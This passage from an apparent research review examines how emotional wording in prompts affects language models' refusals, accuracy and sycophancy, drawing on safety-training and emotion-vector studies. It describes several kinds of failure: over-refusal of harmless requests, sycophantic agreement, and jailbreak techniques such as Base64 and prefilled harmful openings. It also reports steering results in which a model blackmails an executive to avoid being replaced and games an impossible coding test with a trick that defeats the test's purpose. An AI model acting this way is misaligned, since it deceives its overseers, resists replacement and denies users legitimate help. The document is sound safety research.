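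*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes part of this. Using controls trained on the same data, it attributes much of the harm from fine-tuning on this kind of conversation to the change in data rather than to the warm rewriting. The cold models' good results seem to be evidence against that, but training on direct, concise answers might have improved their accuracy enough to hide the same damage. The size of the warmth effect is therefore uncertain. The change in data is a less likely explanation for the additional effect of sadness, because the training data was the same whether or not the user was sad.

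These results on agreement fit objective misalignment well. Training gave more weight to being considerate, and truthfulness fell most when the user was sad, which is when contradicting someone feels least considerate. But the models learned from examples of warm replies and were not rewarded for pleasing anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible causes. Human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training, which would be objective misalignment, or human conversation may contain many cases where people soften the truth, which would be a learned pattern. Their experiment cannot separate the two. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* comes closer to separating them because it also used reinforcement learning centred on empathy, which made models more empathetic but weakened their factual recall and honesty.

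On AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, warm and original models refused at similar rates. If a model weighed its rules against pleasing the user on a single scale, training that changed accuracy by several points should also have changed refusal rates.

A defender of objective misalignment could give three answers. The researchers deliberately kept refusals in the training conversations, so the warm models continued to practise refusing. AdvBench's requests are also blunt, so a model that had become modestly more willing to comply would still refuse them. Most importantly, warmth is different from helpfulness. A model can refuse warmly, and a judge who values consideration may accept that. Anyone who gives this last answer must concede that rewarding considerate replies does not in itself weaken the rules. The pressure would have to come from rewarding substantive help, which the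 study did not vary.

### Comfort in place of an answer

The same distinction comes up in the main objection to objective misalignment, which is that distress can make models less helpful. Miao and colleagues found that distressed users often received sympathy but no answer to a harmless question. The natural defense of the explanation is that judges reward comfort, so models learn to provide it.

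This doesn't work as it stands. Let $A$ be the value that judges place on the answer, $C$ the value they place on comfort, and $R$ the penalty for any risk in answering. A reply that does both scores $A + C - R$, and a reply that only comforts scores $C$. The difference is

$$(A + C - R) - C = A - R$$

A model can offer sympathy whether or not it gives the answer. A reward for comfort can therefore explain why a reply that withholds the answer is sympathetic rather than curt, but not why the model withholds it. However much judges like sympathy, adding the answer lowers the reward only if the answer's risk outweighs its value.

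To explain that, distress would have to lower $A$ or raise $R$. Raising $R$ is plausible, given how much more cautious AI judges became about vulnerable users, but that would change the safety score, not the reward for helpfulness. Alternatively, the values might not simply add. Judges may consider a sympathetic reply worse if it includes practical information. If so, they should prefer the version without an answer when they see both. That would be easy to check, but such a preference would be surprising when the user had asked a question.

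Counting comfort as a kind of helpfulness also means that objective misalignment no longer predicts that distress will make models more willing to help with borderline requests. The explanation is then testable only if someone measures $A$, $C$ and $R$ on a reward model before looking at the assistant's replies. For instance, if models withhold answers because of risk, sympathy without an answer should be common for questions that sound dangerous and rare for a question about soup. Miao and colleagues took all their harmless requests from safety benchmarks, so we can't test this prediction with their results.

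### Accuracy where no rule is at stake

Objective misalignment is about conflicts with rules, so it predicts little about most tests of accuracy. Warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except for the smaller Llama, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Mentioning the stakes did not widen the gap between warm and original models, so there is no sign that training a model to be considerate makes it more responsive to a line about the user's career.

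The explanation predicts errors when the truth is unwelcome, as when a sad user has stated a false belief. It doesn't easily explain why warm models lost 7.43 points on plain questions, where the user had expressed no feeling or opinion, so there were no feelings to protect. Damage from the fine-tuning data would explain those errors more simply.

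## Data mismatch: requests that safety training did not cover

The data mismatch explanation assumes that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, that a model's abilities carry over to new kinds of request better than its caution does, and that emotional requests are one of these new kinds.

Only the last premise is about emotion, and it is the weakest. The others have decent support, although much of the evidence comes from small or older models.

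### What a safety dataset can lack

Safety data is also a small part of the fine-tuning for the Olmo 3 models that reason before they answer. Ettinger and colleagues used 89,642 safety prompts for the smaller one, about 4 percent of the total. But the range of the examples matters more than their number, because a small dataset can teach a broad rule if it is varied enough.

Safety data might miss a topic. If it included nothing about a particular poison that pretraining text describes, a model might explain how to make that poison, whatever the tone of the request.

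The data might also cover a topic in only one style. The usual example is a request in Base64, a code that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. A large model can learn to read Base64 in pretraining but be given examples of refusals only in plain language. A similar problem arises with human languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited 25 language-specific portions of safety datasets and found that less-resourced languages have less data, which is also less thoroughly checked.

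A dataset can also include a style but always give it the same label. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found this in WildGuardMix, one of Olmo 3's three safety datasets, where all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". Each label is reasonable on its own, but a classifier trained on them can learn to treat refusal wording as proof of safety, whatever the rest of the reply says. On a measure of sensitivity to refusal cues at the start of a reply, the most sensitive classifier scored 37.72 percent, compared with 0.71 percent for control text. Adding more refusals of the same kind would not help, because the dataset lacks replies that sound like refusals but are harmful.

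### Whether emotional requests are missing

Base64 encoding disguises every word that safety training might have linked to refusal. Adding "I'm desperate" to a request leaves the rest of it unchanged, so a model that has learned to refuse requests for poison recipes still receives the word "poison". This is a good reason to expect emotional wording to have little effect on openly harmful requests, and Miao and colleagues found almost no effect.

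Emotional language is also common in pretraining data, because people write about fear, grief and anger in novels, letters and forum posts. Later training probably includes some too. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data has 83,054 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports that the full collection holds 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users are not representative and include many power users, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), but it would be surprising if none of them wrote while upset. The safety data also includes messages from real users, since *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) lists queries from public chat logs among the four sources of WildGuardMix.

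Safety training therefore probably contains some emotional requests, though they might be rare. Published counts are hard to find, and WildGuardMix's labels can't be used to produce one. They record whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal, but not the user's tone.

Such a count could take fairly little work. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes automatic classifiers that look for emotional cues such as loneliness in users' messages, and similar classifiers could label the prompts in a safety dataset. A simple search for emotion words would miss too much. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) reviews evidence that people often express distress indirectly, for example through anger or bodily complaints. People would also need to check a sample of the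 labels by hand, because automatic labels can be systematically wrong. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) includes a case in which the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 flagged apparently well-meant medical advice as unsafe.

If 1 percent of Olmo 3's 89,642 safety prompts expressed distress, that would be about 900 prompts, which might be enough for a model to learn something from. What it learned would depend less on that total than on how many of the prompts were harmful and how many of the target replies gave an answer.

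The more plausible gap is in harmful requests that are also emotional. Safety data may contain many blunt harmful requests and many messages from people in crisis, but few desperate pleas for help with, say, breaking into a partner's phone. Standard tests could easily miss this gap. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examined AdvBench and a similar test set, HarmBench, and found overt wording that real attackers would rarely use. Both sets also contained considerably more near-duplicates than a same-sized sample of school math problems. A model can do well on such tests without having learned much about requests in other styles.

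### Whether caution carries over to new kinds of prompt

*SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) tested 13 models on 1,442 harmful requests to measure how well safety training carries over from one format to another. Each model received the requests both plainly and with wording designed to defeat safety training. It also had to choose between a harmful answer and a refusal, and to judge whether a given reply was safe. These are the failure rates, in percent, for four of the models.

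| Model | Plain request | Adversarial wording | Multiple choice | Safety judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.00 | 0.02 | 4.30 | 7.66 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.00 | 13.56 | 6.45 | 15.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.08 | 7.37 | 66.08 | 42.96 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.70 | 47.07 | 15.39 | 40.43 |

Almost every model was safe on plain requests and much less reliable on others. However, the last two columns are weak evidence about caution, because a model can pick the wrong option without helping anyone do harm, and some failures were refusals to do the task. For Llama 2 13B, refusals made up 13.87 of the 31.62 percentage points it lost on multiple choice.

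The adversarial wording is more relevant here, but it mixes tests of the two explanations. Some of the six methods disguise the request, for instance as a poem, which tests data mismatch. Others tell the model to begin with an enthusiastic phrase or forbid it to refuse, which puts following instructions in conflict with safety.

A side experiment by Mou and colleagues separates the explanations a little better, although none of its prompts tested emotion. Adding a sentence that gave Mistral 7B the role of an assistant lowered its failure rate under adversarial wording from 47.07 to 26.40 percent. When the researchers also added three worked examples from an ordinary instruction dataset, the rate rose to 43.01 percent. The examples were unrelated to the harmful request, so harmless context can apparently make a model less safe. Several other open models showed the same pattern, but the three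 proprietary models did not.

A newer evaluation, *Risk and Refusal* (2026), tested eight models on emotional messages in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts. Models often refused to engage, and on one collection of Reddit posts, 17.8 to 63.9 percent of replies carried some risk, depending on the model. Telling the models that a post disclosed suicidal thoughts reduced refusals but not risk. A protocol written by clinicians significantly reduced risk in 22 of 24 comparisons, and it also reduced refusals in the models that had refused most.

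The models could therefore respond better than they did by default, as data mismatch predicts when a model has an ability that safety training has not taught it how to use. Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that detailed instructions improve most kinds of work. But instructions don't always help. Miao and colleagues tried a prompt meant to reduce unnecessary refusals of harmless requests from distressed users. By their phrase-based count, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 21 to 15 percent but raised Qwen3-8B's from 23 to 41 percent.

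### The first few words of a reply

Safety training can also be narrow in that it mainly changes the start of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models, token by token, on the same harmful answers. The models differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

A reply that opens with a refusal is much less likely to be harmful, even when the model has had no safety training. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of harmful instructions. When Qi and colleagues forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 percent. Supplying the first words of a harmful answer had the opposite effect on safety-trained models, raising their share of harmful replies from near zero to over 50 percent.

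In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue that training concentrates on the opening of a reply because the training signal is stronger there. The first words influence every later prediction, so errors throughout the reply contribute to how training adjusts them. Later words mainly affect their own predictions, so their signal is weaker and the later parts of a reply keep more of the base model's preferences.

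Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a simpler reason, which is that a base model can already finish a refusal once it has begun. Suppose that training tries to raise the probability $p$ of the next token in an example refusal. The push on that token's raw score $g$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial g} = 1 - p$$

The push is 0.98 for the first token of a refusal if the model gives it a probability of 0.02, but only 0.05 for a later token that the model already gives a probability of 0.95. In Lyu and colleagues' measurements, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but settled at around 0.5, where the push is still about half its maximum. Their proof assumes probabilities close to 1, so models probably learn more from the rest of a refusal than it implies.

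Bach and colleagues look for incomplete learning by finding "base-favored" tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. Finding some is weak evidence because each model's probabilities add up to one, so if the two models differ at all, the base model must favor some tokens. Their intervention is better evidence. Penalizing these tokens while Llama 3.1 8B generated its replies cut the success rate of attacks that supply the opening words of the reply from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, with little change on most other benchmarks.

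These findings suggest how emotion could weaken a refusal. A distressed message makes a sympathetic opening more likely, and if the reply continues without refusing, safety training has less influence over what follows. But a sympathetic opening could just as well lead to a refusal. In Qi and colleagues' test, an opening of just "I apologize" cut the base model's harmful replies from 68.6 to 14.4 percent.

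Safety training can affect more than the opening of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe replies by training in stages, and the improvement extended well past the opening. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before replying, which spreads the effect of training across the assessment. Models also seem to recognize harm better than they act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that researchers can still detect harmful content from a model's internal activity deep into a reply if they insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn.

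### Whether safety training removes harmful behavior

Dziri also suggested that safety training mostly hides harmful behavior rather than removing it. Fine-tuning experiments support her. Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. After six training steps with batches of 64 examples, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. So little training could hardly have taught the model the substance of its new answers, so it must have had most of that knowledge already. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that training makes harmful output less likely but leaves the underlying ability in place.

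Removing the ability would often be a mistake, though. A model needs information about dangerous paracetamol doses to warn someone who has taken too much. The surviving ability also does not explain why a plea works, because it is present when the user asks plainly too. Dziri's suggestion still needs a reason why emotional wording would bring out the behavior, which leads back to how safety data treats emotional requests.

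### When distress becomes a sign of danger

Safety data could also make a model more cautious with upset users. Suppose that a developer's data includes 100 distressed requests, many from people in crisis, and 100 neutral ones. For 90 of the distressed requests, the target reply is a careful non-answer, such as a referral to a crisis service. For the neutral ones, the number is 20. These counts are invented. The odds of a non-answer are then 9 to 1 for distressed requests and 1 to 4 for neutral ones, and their ratio is

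$$\frac{90/10}{20/80} = 36$$

Suppose a model leaves a harmless but slightly dangerous-sounding request unanswered 2 percent of the time when it is worded neutrally. If the model treats distress as a separate clue that multiplies the odds of no answer by 36, the rate for the distressed version rises to 42 percent. For a soup recipe with a 1 in 10,000 chance of going unanswered, the same multiplication gives about 1 in 280.

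A model could learn something better from the same data. Suppose the counts of non-answers break down as follows.

| Training requests | Crisis | Ordinary | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 88 of 88 | 2 of 12 | 90 of 100 |
| Neutral | 5 of 5 | 15 of 95 | 20 of 100 |

Among ordinary requests, 17 percent of the distressed ones and 16 percent of the neutral ones call for a non-answer. If a model can recognize crises from their content, tone therefore adds almost no information about whether to answer. But only 12 of the 200 examples are ordinary requests from distressed people, so a model might instead learn the cruder rule that distress calls for a non-answer.

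Models do learn crude rules of this kind. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, fine-tuned an "uncensored" Llama 3 model to refuse harmful requests, and mixed in about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples. The model then refused 95.75 percent of the school math problems in GSM8K. When they replaced the ordinary examples with 248 harmless requests that closely resembled the harmful ones, the refusal rate on GSM8K fell to 0.99 percent, but compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from 1.36 to 7.95 percent. They argue that harmless wording in a harmful request, even a phrase as general as "Can you help me", can become a trigger for refusal. If so, the wording of a plea could also become a trigger.

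Stock phrases in the replies make the problem worse. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) notes that public safety datasets pair varied prompts with repetitive refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 256 safety examples and 1,024 general ones. When the safety examples contained standard refusals, the model answered only 39 percent of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It declined, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. Deleting the stock refusal sentence from each safety example and keeping the explanation raised the figure to 71 percent. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2 percent on one test and rose from 2 to 6 percent on another.

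These are small training runs, and widely used assistants do not refuse nearly all math problems. More training may correct some of the excess refusals. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), the probability of refusing ordinary prompts reached about 10 percent in the early and middle phases of safety training. Starting safety training earlier does not guarantee better judgment, however. SafeLM, a model described in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), learned safety during pretraining but refused to design a diaper advertisement because it concerned children's products.

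A common way of preparing data could produce the imbalance in the example. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) draws half of its default fine-tuning examples from safety datasets and half from general ones. It tells the model that writes the replies to refuse "safety" prompts clearly and suggest a legitimate alternative, but to answer "general" prompts. If most distressed prompts were in the safety half, distress would predict refusal even though nobody intended it.

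One reply in Miao and colleagues' study looks like the result of such a rule. They asked Llama-3.1-8B how to construct a fictional narrative that resembles a deception. It listed steps after a calm opening, but declined and suggested a mental health professional after a distressed one. *MHSafeEval* (2026) calls a related failure overpathologizing, which means treating normal emotional responses as clinical problems. The reply is only one case, and a model could also have learned from pretraining text to refer distressed people to professionals.

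The imbalance could also be reversed. If most distressed users appeared in the general chat data, where the target reply nearly always helps, distress would predict compliance, and a plea might make the model less likely to refuse. Data mismatch can therefore explain either more refusals or fewer, but the breakdown of the training data would show which to expect before anyone tested the model.

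## A third explanation: patterns of emotion learned from human writing

The learned-pattern explanation starts with pretraining, whereas objective misalignment and data mismatch are both about post-training. To predict what people will write next, a model has to keep track of what they feel, because an angry customer and a satisfied one write different messages. An assistant built on such a model may then respond to emotional wording as people in its pretraining text do.

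This explanation concerns $\ell_{\mathrm{base}}$, the base model's term in the log-odds equation. Unlike the other two, it could also apply to accuracy.

### Polite questions and careful answers

In the simplest version of the explanation, the model has only learned which kinds of text occur together. If courteous questions tend to receive more careful answers, a courteous prompt makes a careful answer more likely:

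$$\frac{P(\text{careful} \mid \text{courteous})}{P(\text{careless} \mid \text{courteous})} = \frac{P(\text{courteous} \mid \text{careful})}{P(\text{courteous} \mid \text{careless})} \times \frac{P(\text{careful})}{P(\text{careless})}$$

Suppose that careful and careless answers are equally common in the pretraining text, that careful ones are right 90 percent of the time and careless ones 50 percent, and that courteous questions are twice as common before careful answers as before careless ones. A base model that reproduced this pattern would be right 70 percent of the time overall and 77 percent of the time after a courteous question.

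Post-training changes the starting odds of a careful answer. If it makes careful answers 99 times as likely as careless ones, courtesy raises accuracy only from 89.6 to 89.8 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how the effect of a real pattern in pretraining text could almost disappear in a modern assistant. Such a small effect would fit the larger accuracy studies, which found no general benefit from emotional wording, so those studies can't rule out the simple version of this explanation.

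### The assistant as a character

In the stronger version, a model forms abstract concepts of emotions such as fear and desperation, and these concepts guide its behaviour even when no emotion word appears. The most detailed evidence comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, April 2026), Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This explanation treats the assistant as a character that the model writes, much as a novelist would. Developers train this character to be helpful, honest and harmless, but they cannot specify what it should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

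If this is right, a desperate plea might lead the model to write an assistant who pities the user and so comforts or agrees with them. It might also lead the model to write an assistant who is desperate too and cuts corners, as desperate people do. Human writing contains many other reactions to a plea, including refusal and indifference, so the character view makes no definite prediction about refusals until someone measures how the base model responds.

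### An earlier search for a mechanism

In *The Good, The Bad, and Why*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended the EmotionPrompt work with pictures and with discouraging additions such as "Your friend Bob is sick". They reported that encouraging material improved performance and discouraging material lowered it. To explain this, they suggested that models have a "reward area" and a "punishment area", comparable to the brain's dopamine system.

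To find the reward area, they averaged Llama 2 13B's internal representations of their encouraging prompts at different layers (a model processes text in a series of layers). They converted each average back into text, which produced strings such as "llamadoagneVerprisefuncRORaggi", and then added these strings to ordinary tasks. They placed the reward area in the deepest layers because strings from those layers worked best on Llama 2.

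The evidence for such an area is weak. Averaging any set of useful prompts, emotional or not, might produce a useful string. The strings also did little for GPT-4. With the string from the final layer, GPT-4 scored higher on three of seven tasks, lower on one, and the same to two decimal places on the other three. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reward system is only one possible explanation. They say that AI models have no emotions themselves but reflect what they learned from their training data.

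### How the researchers found 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues began with a list of 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each emotion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a traveller whose delayed flight makes them miss an important event. The researchers told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, speech and thoughts.

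The researchers fed the stories back into the model and averaged its internal activity from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar h_e$ is the average over the 1,200 stories for emotion $e$, its emotion vector is

$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} \bar h_k$$

They then removed each vector's components along the directions in which the model's activity varies most across emotionally neutral conversations. An emotion vector is "active" at a point in a text when the model's activity there points in a similar direction.

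Subtracting the average over all the emotions removes whatever they have in common, which the emotion vectors of Sun and colleagues retain. So the 171 vectors can distinguish fear from joy, but they are poorly suited to showing how emotional text in general affects a model.

The vectors are arranged much as psychologists would expect, with fear near anxiety and joy near excitement. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a human study, the vectors' main axis of variation correlates with people's ratings of pleasantness at 0.81, and the next axis with their ratings of arousal at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a sanity check, since much simpler representations of words have a similar structure.

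### Doses of Tylenol

The vectors might still respond only to emotional vocabulary. To check, the researchers wrote prompts in which a single number changes the meaning. In one, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol (a brand of paracetamol) for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, activity just before the reply increased for the "afraid" vector and decreased for the "calm" vector.

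In another prompt, the user feels great and wants more after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, so the danger changes but the user's mood does not. The model's early layers showed no clear difference between the two versions, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was much more active for the larger dose. The later layers also accounted for negation. A statement that someone was *not* feeling an emotion activated that emotion's vector in early layers, but hardly at all in late ones.

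These tests are good evidence that the vectors track meaning, but weaker evidence that the meaning is fear, because a vector that represented danger would also pass the dose tests. The tests also suggest that a user's tone may matter less than the facts in a message. A calm user who mentions a dangerous dose of paracetamol could activate the "afraid" vector more than a terrified user who mentions a safe one.

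### The user's emotion and the assistant's

An emotional prompt expresses the user's feelings, but the model has to write the assistant's reply. The researchers compared the vectors at the end of the user's message with those at the last token before the reply. They used eight prompts in which the two speakers' emotions should differ, such as one from a user who has just lost their job. The correlation between the two positions was 0.11. Activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional tone better (a correlation of 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message (0.59).

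The user's emotion can still carry over. In a separate set of twelve prompts, the vector matching the user's situation was generally active just before the reply, such as "desperate" for a user facing eviction. The "loving" vector was active in all twelve, which the researchers link to the assistant's tendency to reply with empathy.

The model has separate representations for the emotion of whoever is speaking and for that of the other person in the conversation. It uses the same ones when the speakers are "Person 1" and "Person 2" instead of "Human" and "Assistant", which would be expected if the assistant is one character among many. The vectors track the emotion that matters for the next few words, and the researchers found no convincing sign of a lasting mood. The model could still use earlier emotional text when it was relevant.

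### Adding desperation and calm

A vector can be active during a behaviour without causing it, so the researchers also steered the model. Steering adds a multiple of an emotion vector to the model's activity $h$ while it runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, n\, \frac{v_e}{\lVert v_e \rVert}$$

Here $n$ is the average size of the activity at that layer and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A strength of 0.05 adds a push one-twentieth of that average size, and a negative strength subtracts the emotion.

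In the first steering test, the model chose between pairs of activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. The researchers turned its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would win 77 percent of its comparisons with "blissful" added and 15 percent with "hostile" added. The vectors can therefore change the model's choices as well as its tone.

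The best-known result comes from a blackmail test. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, and learns from emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. They also gave the model coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, to see whether it would resort to reward hacking, which here means passing the tests with a trick that defeats their purpose. This table gives the results for one blackmail scenario and one coding task.

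| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | 100% |

The rise in blackmail from 22 to 72 percent is a shift of 2.2 in log-odds, slightly more than the shift of 2 in the earlier worked example of a plea. Across all seven coding tasks, raising the strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 increased reward hacking from about 5 percent to about 70 percent. The same change in "calm" reduced it from about 65 percent to about 10 percent.

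In the coding task in the table, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than Python can. In an honest response, it reported that the time limit was too strict. When steered, it exploited the even spacing of the test lists by checking ten of the numbers and applying a formula that would give wrong totals for most other lists. Subtracting "calm" led it to write "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT" and question whether it was supposed to cheat. Its reasoning showed no obvious emotion when "desperate" was added, so that vector must do more than make desperate words more likely.

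Other emotions had more complicated effects. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so an unpleasant emotion alone isn't enough to increase it. These results also help rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the model's activity increases blackmail. Adding "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025 and then reduced it, because a very angry Alex told the whole company about the affair and lost his leverage. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, apparently by removing the model's hesitation.

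All of this resembles human behaviour, which supports the stronger version of the explanation. But some of the resemblance is easy to read into the results afterwards. If "happy" had increased blackmail, people could easily have attributed that to overconfidence. The results for "desperate" and "calm" are more persuasive because most people would have predicted them.

### Sycophancy and harshness

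Steering with "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher and had mixed effects on sycophancy.

In one example, a user believes their paintings predict the future and is scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory. Adding "loving" at a strength of 0.1 made it call the paintings a "profound gift". Subtracting "loving" made it reject the belief more bluntly, and subtracting "calm" made it swear at the user and tell them in capital letters to see a psychiatrist.

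These results suggest how sadness could make a model agree more with the user, an effect Ibrahim and colleagues found in models trained to be warmer. Sadness could activate "loving" before the reply, and "loving" makes the model more sycophantic. However, in the eight prompts that compared the user with the assistant, "loving" rose before the reply every time, even when the user only wanted to talk about 3,000-year-old honey. To explain an effect of sadness, "loving" would have to rise more for sad users than for neutral users asking the same question.

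The effect of "calm" also seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' results on Llama 3.1-8B. Calm is a low-arousal emotion, but steering Llama toward lower arousal reduced its agreement with users' political opinions from 78 to 61 percent. However, the models and tests differ. Picking the user's side in a multiple-choice question about politics is not much like humouring someone who claims to foresee floods, so the two kinds of agreement may have different causes.

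### Before and after post-training

If emotional responses come from pretraining, the base model should already have them. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the same 171 vectors just before the reply in both the base version of Sonnet 4.5 and the finished assistant. Some prompts were neutral, and others were emotionally charged or otherwise challenging, such as a question about how the model feels about being discontinued.

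Across the emotions, activity in the base model and the assistant correlated at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for challenging ones. Squaring these figures shows that a straight-line prediction from the base model would capture 69 percent of the variation in the assistant's emotional profile for neutral prompts, but only 45 percent for challenging ones. The assistant therefore inherited much of its profile from the base model, but post-training changed it too.

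The third correlation, 0.90, compares the changes. Let $a(N)$ and $a(C)$ be the average activity of the vectors on neutral and challenging prompts, and let $d = a_{\mathrm{post}} - a_{\mathrm{base}}$ be the change that post-training made. Then

$$a_{\mathrm{post}}(C) - a_{\mathrm{post}}(N) = \left[a_{\mathrm{base}}(C) - a_{\mathrm{base}}(N)\right] + \left[d(C) - d(N)\right]$$

The left side is the difference between the assistant's reactions to challenging and neutral prompts. If post-training had changed both reactions by the same amount, the last bracket would be zero and the whole difference would come from the base model. A correlation of 0.90 means that the two changes have nearly the same pattern across emotions, but it doesn't measure their size, and the change was somewhat larger for challenging prompts. So the assistant's reaction looks mostly inherited from the base model, with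 a nearly uniform adjustment from post-training.

The adjustment made the assistant more subdued. Vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" became more active, while "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" became less active. When a user praised the model as basically perfect, the base version sounded flattered, but the finished assistant disagreed and said the praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

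This comparison supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. First, the researchers assumed that each vector means the same thing in both versions, which they support with other evidence but did not measure directly here. Second, the assistant can inherit an emotion concept from the base model without inheriting its effect. The two versions had very similar preferences among activities, except that the assistant had a weaker preference for misaligned and unsafe tasks, so post-training changed the model most in the area that matters for refusals.

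A pattern inherited from pretraining was not necessarily learned from human writing. When the researchers asked the base model about being discontinued, its response described it as an AI assistant that Anthropic had created to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". Its pretraining text presumably included material about AI assistants, and perhaps some written by them. Part of its emotional profile could therefore come from earlier chatbots that had been trained to be kind.

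### Repeats on open models

Researchers have since looked for the same vectors in models that anyone can download. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B with two sets of stories, one written by each model. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) ran 205,200 new stories, written by Claude, through the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The table gives the correlations between the vectors' main axes and human ratings.

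| Model | Pleasantness | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B (base) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The figures for the two smaller models are the highest from any layer and either set of stories, so they make the results look somewhat stronger than they are. Arousal was much less reliable than pleasantness. With the stories that Apertus wrote, the correlation for arousal never exceeded 0.21 in either model. In Gemma 2, arousal was a distinct second axis only in later layers and with the full set of 171 emotions, and Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

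The Gemma 2 result shows that a model can have an organised set of emotion concepts without post-training. But Hollowell also found a correlation of 0.48 with pleasantness in the model's word embeddings, the fixed representations of individual tokens before the model takes context into account, so some of the map comes directly from vocabulary. A good map is only weak evidence for the learned-pattern explanation, which also requires the concepts to influence behaviour.

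Neither of these studies steered the models, but others have. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behaviour at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters, sometimes with side effects such as Qwen models producing Chinese text. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who did not know the conditions agreed that steering between joy and anger changed the tone of the output. Steering toward anger also turned much of the text into garbled profanity. These findings give limited support to the results on Claude, because changing a model's tone is much easier than making it decide to blackmail someone.

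Another test is to remove a vector, which shows whether a model normally relies on it. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed eight emotion directions from two small Qwen2.5 models that were judging whether tweets were positive or negative. As a control, they removed random directions, disturbing the models' activity by a similar amount. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than the control did in one model and 1.10 in the other. On sentences from film reviews, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, neither statistically significant. Even on a task about emotional tone, these models seem to rely on the emotion directions only slightly more than on random ones.

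### Emotion concepts and feelings

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that depends on these concepts and resembles how a person acts under the influence of an emotion. They stress that their results do not show that a model feels anything. The same vectors respond to the assistant, the user and fictional characters, and a model could represent a character's emotion without feeling it.

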